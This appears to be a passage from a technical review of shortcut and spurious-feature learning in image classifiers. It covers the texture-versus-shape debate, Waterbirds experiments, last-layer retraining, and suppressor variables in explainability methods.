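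Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that the order of learning also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimiser that is popular because it trains faster. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one after another, from strongest to weakest, and takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a feature of strength s. Muon evens out the size of each update across directions, so the network learns all features at the same rate.

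In one experiment, convolutional networks were trained with SGD or Muon to recognize handwritten digits. Each training picture had one extra lit pixel, at a position that depended on the digit. The SGD network relied on the digit alone for much longer than the Muon network did. After training, on pictures in which the pixel and the digit disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Making the pixel brighter reversed the advantage, and Muon was then more accurate on digits without the pixel.

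This suggests that simplicity alone does not determine which feature a network learns. A lit pixel in a fixed place is about as simple as a visual feature can be, yet SGD favoured the digit unless the pixel was too bright. How strongly a feature appears in the data evidently matters too, as in the availability account. Learning the strongest feature first helps when it is the core feature but does harm when it is the cue.

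### From synthetic images to photographs

The ranking of colour, shape and texture in the Trifeature experiments does not carry over directly to photographs. Texture came last in those experiments, but networks trained on ImageNet often follow texture rather than shape when the two conflict. Their layers may still encode the shape, as *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out. Untrained networks encoded the artificial Trifeature textures poorly, and the texture of fur or feathers in a photograph may be much easier to extract.

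The broader claim that availability matters has better support. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time and the background's predictiveness varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where it matched the bird and fell on pictures where it conflicted. Both changes were far larger than they would be for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on the conflicting pictures. These changes test the claim fairly directly because they made the background less available without making it less predictive. However, the Waterbirds pictures are composites, so they are only partly natural.

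Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in unedited photographs of celebrities. The networks had to predict the label "attractive", and smiling was the accompanying feature. This case is less clear, because the people who assigned the labels may have considered a smile part of being attractive.

Scimeca and colleagues also used photographs of faces, selecting training pictures in which age, gender and ethnicity each perfectly predicted a two-way label. All three types of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these features fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on new pictures of the same kind, so the networks were probably also using something that nobody had labelled. Experimenters know every feature that could predict the label in Trifeature, but not in photographs, where the feature easiest for a network to learn may be one they haven't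 listed.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, avoided the need for such a list by extracting 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They define a feature's complexity as

K = 1 − (average over layers of how much a linear probe can learn about the feature from that layer).

A feature is simple if probes can read it from the first layers onwards, and complex if it appears only in the last layers. The simplest features included detectors for grass, sky and plain colours, and the more complex ones included those for ears and other object parts. Simple features dominated early in training and complex ones emerged gradually, much as in the experiments with artificial data. Complex features tended to contribute less to the network's decisions.

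So in at least one network trained on ordinary photographs, some typical accompanying features are among the easiest to extract. But Fel and colleagues could not hold constant how well features predicted the labels, and simple features may have been more important partly because they predicted better. They also found that the most important features became readable from earlier layers as training went on, so some features may have become simple because the network relied on them.

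## Do ImageNet networks rely on texture more than shape?

The best-known evidence that ImageNet networks rely on texture rather than shape comes from an experiment published in 2018. Researchers have argued about it ever since, and much of the argument is about how to build the test images.

Texture here means a surface pattern such as fur, scales or brickwork. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so it is a core feature, unlike an arm or a patch of grass that appears alongside an object. But skin alone, like the wheels of a car, isn't enough to identify the object. A network that relies on it can fail to recognize a drawing or plastic toy of an elephant.

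### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested networks and people on pictures with little or no texture, in which objects were filled in with black or reduced to their edges. The networks recognised far fewer of these pictures than people did. This could mean that networks rely on texture, or only that they are bad at recognising pictures unlike photographs.

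To separate the two explanations, they made *cue-conflict* images, which look more like photographs but combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 texture pictures, three for each category. The texture for an animal was a close-up of its skin or fur, while the texture for a bottle was a picture crowded with bottles. All four networks in the study recognised all of these pictures. A style-transfer program then redrew the object photographs, keeping their layout but matching the surface statistics of the texture pictures. This gave 1,280 images, of which 1,200 combined two different categories.

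One image shows a cat with the skin of an Indian elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

For the whole set, Geirhos and colleagues computed

shape share = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape is the number of answers that name the category of the shape, and n_texture the number that name the category of the texture. Answers that name neither don't count. People had a shape share of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

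The formula for shape share leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the test on their own ResNet-50. Its answer matched the shape in 11.7% of the images and the texture in 48.4%, which gives a shape share of 19.5%. In the remaining 40%, its answer matched neither.

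Geirhos and colleagues also made images with conflicting shape and texture without style transfer, by cutting the silhouette of one object out of a texture picture and leaving the background white. The networks favored texture less strongly on these images. The researchers consider the images harder to interpret, but the result was an early sign that the answer depends on how one creates the conflict.

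### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

If networks follow texture because it predicts the label in ImageNet, removing that link should change their behaviour. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph has the surface style of a randomly chosen painting. The object's shape mostly survives, but its texture no longer predicts the class. They made the cue-conflict test images with a different style-transfer program, so that a network couldn't do well on the test just by adapting to one program's output.

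To check that texture had become useless, they trained BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small patches. With patches nine pixels wide, a BagNet had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10.0% of stylized ones. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylized pictures.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the share of ResNet-50's decisions that matched shape rather than texture from 22% to 81%. The architecture stayed the same, so convolution does not force a network to rely on texture more than shape.

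The paper's title also says that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The evidence for that is mixed:

| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Object detection score | Error on corrupted pictures (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

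The network trained only on stylized pictures, which had the 81% shape share, was the least accurate and did no better than the ordinary network on this set of corrupted pictures. But it outperformed the ordinary network on most of a second set of distortions, including added noise and low contrast, though not on blur. The gains in the table come from mixing the two datasets, and a mixture may help simply because it is more varied.

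Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, give another reason for doubt. They estimated how many of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage encode shape and how many encode texture. A unit adds to the shape count if its activations agree across pairs of pictures with the same shape but different textures, and to the texture count if they agree across pairs with the same texture but different shapes. The ordinary network had 349 units for shape and 692 for texture, while the network trained on stylized pictures had 536 for shape and 477 for texture. The most accurate network, in the last row of the table, had 376 for shape and 640 for texture, a balance close to the ordinary network's.

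These counts are mainly useful for comparing networks, not as literal measures of how much a network relies on shape. A BagNet limited to nine-pixel patches still scored 276 for shape, although it can't detect an object's outline.

### Shape in the layers, texture in the answers

A network that classifies images by texture may still encode their shape. Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 after ordinary training and fitted linear probes to their activations on cue-conflict images. Guessing among the 16 categories would give 6.25% accuracy. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. At the corresponding point in ResNet-50, they identified shape with 66.2% accuracy and texture with 80.9%. Accuracy for shape fell in the remaining layers. Both networks therefore encoded much information about shape that their answers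 did not reflect.

Hermann and colleagues also trained new networks to name either the shape or the texture in images where the two varied independently. When the images were large letters made of small letters, the networks learned to name the large letter (the shape) at least as accurately as the small one (the texture), and AlexNet learned the large letter faster. This is further evidence that the preference for texture comes from ImageNet training rather than the networks' design.

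One suspected cause of the reliance on texture was the usual practice of training on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a picture. A small crop often cuts through an object's outline but leaves its texture intact. Training ResNet-50 only on central crops raised its shape share from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues then kept random crops but added other alterations one after another.

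| Training of ResNet-50 | Names the shape | Names the texture | Shape share | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| + alterations applied more often, longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

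The last network follows shape more often than texture, even though its training included no stylized pictures. Its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet classes also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. At least for smaller shifts toward shape, accuracy on ordinary photographs need not fall. Another ResNet-50, trained with the crops, colour changes and blur of the SimCLR method, had a shape share of 40.4% and an accuracy of 76.3%.

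Changing the network's design had a much smaller effect. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that transformers use, lowered the shape share from 23.2% to 20.2%.

### Objections to the images and the score

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three objections to the cue-conflict test. Style transfer carries over colour and small contours along with the texture, so an answer that seems based on texture may be based on one of these instead. The texture also fills the background, so it covers far more of the picture than the shape does. The people in the study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

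The second objection has direct support. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck, 2023) cites work by Tartaglini and colleagues in which the preference for texture fell significantly when the background was blank. The third is harder to judge. Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group of participants to ignore shape and pick the texture, but this group still often picked the shape. The icons could have contributed to that, but so could unrecognisable textures.

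Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found evidence of such textures. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in cue-conflict images and measured how much their answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

They also criticise the score, because a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape share as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A rising share may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at textures. The share also depends on which answers are permitted. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all the ImageNet classes, the networks named the shape in an average of 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. When they restricted the choice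 to the test's own categories, the averages were 20% and 30%. This raised the shape share from about 16% to 40% with the same networks and images.

Kim and colleagues' replacement test shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. A network's sensitivity to shape is the average of 1/r over the shape pictures, where r is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all classes. Sensitivity to texture is calculated the same way from the texture pictures. Texture's share of the two sensitivities combined was 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But Kim and colleagues chose classes that both people and networks recognise easily, and they aimed for cues of equal strength, so the nearly even result may be due as much to those choices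 as to ResNet-50.

A more basic objection would apply even to perfect cue-conflict images. They measure which cue a network prefers when two conflict, but not how much it depends on either cue in an ordinary photograph. A network might classify anything with elephant skin as an elephant, yet still recognise an elephant whose skin texture has been smoothed away.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

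Burgert and colleagues measured dependence by weakening one feature of a photograph and recording how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, meaning the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
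- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

Twenty people saw the same pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of names without icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
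|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing removed much of the texture, but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% lost more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from smoothing. The exceptions include zebra, spider's web and stone wall.

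Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule, which counted an answer only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. When the most probable category counted as the answer instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% after the finer shuffle and 84% after smoothing, so the shuffle still caused the larger drop.

Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied only the lines along the tile borders onto the unshuffled photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, these lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and the full shuffle reduced it to 7%, so the lines explain much of the drop but not all of it. ConvNeXt V2 kept 91% of its accuracy with the lines alone, so some of its advantage over the basic ResNet-50 may come from tolerating false edges rather than using shape better.

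### How much did each alteration remove?

Shuffling and smoothing were not equally severe, so the columns of that table are not directly comparable. Burgert and colleagues measured that the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, a reply from July 2026, tries to put both alterations on one scale. Simple measures of pixels and edges won't do, because moving a picture by five pixels ruins its score for shape and leaves the object just as recognisable. The reply instead describes each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and asks how well these separate the 16 categories:

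J = (spread between the category averages) / (spread within the categories).

The damage done by an alteration is then

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original,

which is zero if the categories remain as distinct as before. The experiments used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and a smooth warping of the picture to disrupt shape, which avoids false edges. Across the range of damage that both alterations covered, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. This reverses the ranking in Burgert and colleagues' study and suggests that the networks depend more on texture.

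The reversal isn't final either. Two alterations that do equal damage by hand-designed measures may not do equal damage to the information a network uses. The scale also comes from the same 800 pictures it measures, with up to 512 numbers per picture, so it may partly reflect their quirks. Blur weakens shape as well as texture. In the paper's check, it left only 57% of one of the two shape measures, so blurred contours may account for some of the lost accuracy.

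### Scrambling activations instead of pixels

Farahat and colleagues avoided false edges in another way. They first trained a network whose units each respond to only a small patch of the picture, as narrow as 11 pixels, and froze its weights. A second network, which could combine evidence from the whole picture, then learned to classify pictures from the first network's activations. At test time, they moved the activations to random positions. This changed only the arrangement of the local features, so any loss of accuracy shows that the second network used the arrangement.

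Scrambling the images reduced performance greatly for sketches, which have no texture, and fairly little for a collection of animal photographs. ImageNet fell in between, but the effect varied by class. With 11-pixel patches, the share of performance that remained ranged from 5% to 91%. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebra were among the least affected classes, and water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among the most affected. An average over classes therefore depends heavily on which ones a test includes, and both the cue-conflict test and the suppression test use only 16 categories.

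Farahat and colleagues found that networks use spatial relations only up to an intermediate size. Even for sketches, their two-part networks improved little when units in the first part took input from patches more than 47 pixels wide. A patch of that width covers about 4% of the picture. They prefer the terms "local" and "global" to "texture" and "shape", because a dog's nose is both a local feature and a shape. Their two-part networks are unusual, however, and a standard ResNet-50 may combine features differently.

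### Claims that hold under both designs

Training matters more than the use of convolution in both cue-conflict and suppression tests. Training with stylized pictures or altered crops changed the shape share of a ResNet-50, and a modern training procedure raised the accuracy that a ResNet-50 kept after the finer shuffle from 28% to 62%. The subject of the pictures also matters. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and aerial images, where classes such as farmland look much like textures. These networks lost substantial accuracy when the texture was smoothed, while networks for everyday photographs lost little.

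Both designs also indicate that convolutional networks with basic ImageNet training depend more on small-scale detail than people do. The "texture" in a cue-conflict image includes small contours, and a 6 × 6 shuffle cuts through small parts, so neither test can show whether the important detail is a surface pattern or the shape of a part. The general claim that texture matters more than shape does not hold, because the ranking changes with the background, the permitted answers, the class and the strength of the suppression.

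There is more agreement that these networks make little use of an object's complete outline. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when each picture was cut into nine pieces and the pieces were shuffled. A network with a high shape share doesn't necessarily use the complete outline either. Islam and colleagues trained a small network to trace the object in each picture from the activations of the ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures. For a bird that the ResNet-50 had classified correctly, they could recover only part of the outline.

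## Does a network use every feature it encodes?

Linear probes could decode an object's shape from the layers of ImageNet networks that classified images mostly by texture. Any network, even a very small one, can encode a feature that has little effect on its output.

### Two numbers and an output layer

Suppose the next-to-last layer of a bird classifier has only two units. The first, b, is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second, g, is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The network answers "waterbird" if the score

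s = w_b · b + w_g · g

is positive. With the weights (1, 0), the score is simply b. A probe can read the background from g without a single error, but swapping the background leaves the score unchanged. The layer encodes the background perfectly, and the network doesn't use it.

With the weights (2, 3), the background outweighs the bird. A waterbird on water scores 5, but a waterbird on land scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. On a plain grey background, where g = 0, the same bird scores 2 and the network classifies it correctly. The two networks have identical representations, so no probe of this layer could distinguish them.

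Real units rarely keep features so neatly separate. Suppose instead that the two units are r₁ = b + g and r₂ = b − g. Each now responds to the background as strongly as to the bird, but with weights of ½ and ½ the background cancels and the score is again b. Let v be the direction in which the activations move when only the background changes, here (1, −1). A linear output layer ignores the background exactly when

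w · v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ = 0.

This condition involves the weights of all the units, so looking at one unit can't settle whether the network uses the background.

A feature in an earlier layer can also disappear before it reaches the output. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* argues that, for a network whose units set negative values to zero, a linear separation between two kinds of picture at some layer is necessary but not sufficient for the network to treat them differently. It isn't sufficient because a later layer can remove the separation. For example, a unit that computes max(0, g − 2) outputs 0 for both backgrounds, and if every other unit in its layer does too, the difference is lost. The argument for necessity is weaker because it assumes that a single unit must be active for one kind of picture and inactive for the other, whereas a network could spread the difference over several units.

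### Waterbirds

The standard dataset for studying this gap is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of a collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto photographs of places. The label is whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the training set has 4,795 pictures:

| | Water background | Land background |
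|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images in each class, and the correlation between the two is 0.87. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set, so errors in the two small groups, where the background doesn't match the bird, hardly lower it. Researchers therefore usually also report accuracy in the worst of the four groups.

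Sagawa and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 to minimise average error, as is usual. Its average accuracy on new pictures was 97.3%, but its accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0%. It classified every training picture correctly, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new exceptions. They then trained networks to minimise the error of the worst group, a method called group DRO. Combined with a strong penalty on large weights, this raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%.

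Some of the errors in such figures come from incorrect labels. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three of the species labelled "waterbird" are landbirds. If a network sees one of them on land and answers "landbird", its correct answer is counted as an error.

### Retraining only the output layer

A network may score low on the worst group because it never learned to recognise the birds, or because it learned their features but the background outweighs them in its predictions. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these explanations by testing networks on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. They used ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on versions of Waterbirds with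 different correlations. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Background matches the bird in training | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Trained on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that had never seen a conflicting picture recognised 94% of the birds when they were shown without a background. Its own class units gave the right answers, so it was using the bird features as well as encoding them. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird on grey and for the background alone. The bird and the background compete, much as in the network with weights 2 and 3.

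The last row shows why worst-group accuracy needs a comparison. A network trained only on grey pictures can't have learned from Waterbirds which backgrounds go with which birds, but on pictures with backgrounds it did about as badly as the network trained at 95%. Unfamiliar scenery evidently lowers accuracy too. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because both networks trained on birds with scenery behind them. The stronger correlation lowered worst-group accuracy by 18 points.

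Kirichenko and colleagues also made the background the label and the bird the accompanying feature. At a correlation of 95%, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with birds in the pictures and 93.1% without them. So a bird can mislead the networks in the same way a background can, and the networks don't always favour the background.

If the representation already encodes the bird, changing the output weights should be enough to recover it. Kirichenko and colleagues froze everything below the output layer and fitted a new linear classifier to the 2,048 activations, using about 500 held-out pictures with equal numbers from all four groups. They repeated this ten times with different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They call this deep feature reweighting.

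Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a network stops using a cue that is right 95% of the time. The new output layer is effectively a linear probe for the bird, and its success shows that the frozen layers encoded the bird. The old layer received the same activations, so its errors show how much of that information the network had left unused.

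The balanced pictures alone could not have taught the network to recognise birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues used them to retrain all the layers from scratch, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%. In another experiment, they removed every conflicting picture from the data used to train the lower layers. That network's worst-group accuracy was 31.9%, and fitting a new output layer to balanced data raised it to 89.9%.

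Retraining the output layer had a smaller effect on the preference for texture. Fitting a new output layer to Stylized-ImageNet raised the shape share of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the share after training the whole network on the same images.

### Where did the network learn the birds?

The networks learned most of their bird features from ImageNet, so these results are easy to over-interpret. A ResNet-50 never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% accuracy in the worst group once Kirichenko and colleagues gave it a new output layer, while one trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached only 53.9%.

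Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found the same with other networks. A large ConvNeXt, pretrained on a bigger ImageNet collection with classes for many of the same birds, scored 94.0% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after, with a new output layer each time. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features. Its results show that training on correlated pictures left existing knowledge of birds largely intact, but give much less evidence about whether such training would have produced that knowledge.

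Photographs of celebrities are better evidence on that point. The task is to recognise blond hair, and 94% of the people labelled "blond" are women. A network trained from random weights classified 39.8% of the worst group correctly, and a new output layer raised this to 85.0%. ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%, so training on the celebrity photographs must have taught the network something about hair. The celebrity dataset is more than 30 times as large as Waterbirds.

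With artificial pictures, the outcome depends on how strong the correlation is. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from random weights to sort digits into five pairs, each with its own colour. When colour and pair agreed in 95% of the training pictures, training a new output layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%. When they always agreed, accuracy rose from zero to 77.3%, short of the 94.5% that a network reached when colour was uninformative. The representation therefore lacked some information about the digits, or at least held it in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

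They also returned to pictures with a handwritten digit above a car or truck, in which Shah and colleagues had found that networks ignored the vehicle. When the digit and vehicle were perfectly correlated in training, a new output layer could recover little about the vehicle. It did about as well on a network trained only on the digits, where it scored 61.4%. What the first network encoded about vehicles may thus be incidental, like the features that probes find in untrained networks. When the digit and vehicle conflicted in 1% or 5% of the training pictures, the vehicle became much easier to recover, and the comparison with the digits-only network no longer explained the result.

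Izmailov and colleagues trained new output layers to find out what group DRO changes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With new output layers, it was 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. Group DRO had apparently improved how the network weighted its features without improving its representation of the birds. Results were similar on their other datasets.

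A new output layer doesn't always help. Izmailov and colleagues found that it seldom improved the network's performance on chest X-rays in which a drain often accompanies a collapsed lung, perhaps because the original layer already weighted the features well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also examined medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that networks remain susceptible to spurious correlations after the last layer is retrained.

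### When bird and background never disagree

To fit the new output layer, someone has to supply labelled pictures in which bird and background don't match. Without them, b and g in the two-unit example are always equal, so the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 3) all classify every training picture correctly, and the labels don't determine which weights to use.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing information through the network's own activations. They used the vision transformer DINOv2 and built a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training images, all showing birds on matching backgrounds. Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy in the worst group.

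They then pasted 64 other birds onto both kinds of background and averaged the difference in activations within each pair:

δ = average of (z_water − z_land), v = δ / ‖δ‖.

Here z is the list of activations. Since the bird is the same in both pictures of a pair, v should capture the background alone, and nobody has to say what kind of bird it is. During training, they added a penalty to the usual error on the labels. In its simplest form, the penalty is

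λ · average of (∇s · v)²,

where ∇s · v is the rate at which the score s changes as the activations move along v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear output layer, ∇s · v is just w · v, so the penalty pushes the network towards the condition for ignoring the background. Of the three sets of weights above, only (1, 0) escapes it.

When all layers were trained with different versions of this penalty, worst-group accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%. Images synthesised for the class units showed mostly branches and water after ordinary training, and birds after training with the penalty.

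So internal representations did supply information that the labels could not, but other factors contributed. One picture in each of the 64 pairs has a conflicting background, so the experiment did include conflicting pictures, only without class labels. Someone also had to suspect the background and be able to vary it separately. And DINOv2 was pretrained on a vast number of photographs, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a convolutional network trained from scratch.

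The experiment also shows that training can reduce a network's use of a feature without removing the encoding. With the simple penalty, the network largely stopped relying on the background, but the original direction still detected it almost perfectly. Another version of the penalty multiplies the rate of change by the activation along v. A network can reduce this penalty by shrinking the activation, and with this version the background became unreadable in the final layer.

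When v stayed fixed, the network learned to encode the background along a different direction, which the penalty didn't cover, so Fel and colleagues recalculated v every 100 training steps. In a related test, they removed linear traces of the background from a middle layer. A new linear probe then did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

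Directions computed from paired averages worked better for the penalty than directions from linear probes. A probe uses whichever direction best detects the background, and that direction may include things unrelated to the background.

### Suppressor variables

Stefan Haufe and colleagues explained in 2014, in a paper on brain imaging, why the best linear classifier may put weight on an input that is unrelated to the label. Such an input is called a *suppressor variable*. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, restate the example. The label z is 1 or −1. The first input is the label plus noise, and the second is the noise alone:

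x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η.

If the noise η is either 2 or −2, there are four cases:

| Label z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The sign of x₁ gives the right label in only two of the four rows. x₂ doesn't predict the label by itself, because each of its values occurs equally often with both labels. But x₁ − x₂ equals the label in all four rows. The best linear rule has the weights (1, −1), and someone who used the size of the weights to measure importance would conclude that x₂ matters as much as x₁.

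The weight on a suppressor can even be the larger of the two. Suppose x₂ contains noise that is only correlated with the noise in x₁. Let c be that correlation, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of the two noises. The best rule subtracts the noise it would expect in x₁ given x₂, so

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂.

With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, the suppressor gets 2.4 times the weight of the only input that carries information about the label.

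Lighting could play this role in photographs. Suppose two bird species differ in how dark their feathers are, and someone photographs them in front of a white wall under changing light. The brightness of the feathers then depends on both the species and the light, while that of the wall depends only on the light. A good classifier would compare the feathers with the wall, although the wall looks the same on average for both species. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the labelled one as possible suppressors in images. It also gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

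Earlier examples showed that a feature can correlate with the label without the network using it. A network can also use a feature, called a suppressor, that doesn't correlate with the label. Whether "using" is the right word depends on what changes. Darkening only the wall in the photograph changes the score, but dimming the lamp darkens the feathers and wall together and leaves the score the same. Editing the wall tests how the network computes its score, while dimming the lamp tests how the score varies with the light in the room. Haufe and colleagues argue that such cases call into question what it means for a model to base its decision on a feature.

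This matters because people often take "important" to mean "related to the label". *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a feature as important only if it depends statistically on the label. By this standard, a feature can be unimportant even if it has a large weight or altering it has a large effect. A doctor who assumes that important features are related to the disease might reject a sound model because it gives weight to age, or look for a nonexistent link between age and the disease. A suppressor can still cause errors later. If the wall in new photographs has its own lamp, subtracting the wall's brightness adds noise instead of removing it.

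For linear models there is a simple way to screen out suppressors, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output,

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, s).

In the example, s = z, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The covariance measures which inputs vary with the output. By design, it does not measure which inputs would change the output if someone altered them, so the covariance and a test of use can't replace each other.

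Nonlinear models are harder. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, approximate the model near one input by a linear rule and then apply the covariance idea to similar examples. Their illustration has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

The label is the sign of s₁ · s₂. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes the disturbance from both signals. The linear rule gives x₃ a nonzero weight near most inputs, whereas the corrected method gives it zero weight.

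The same illustration shows that an input can be important without being associated with the label on its own. As with an exclusive or, neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label alone, so discarding every input that has no individual association with the label would remove both signals along with the disturbance. Similarly, a single pixel in a photograph may carry no information about the object even when a pattern of pixels identifies it.

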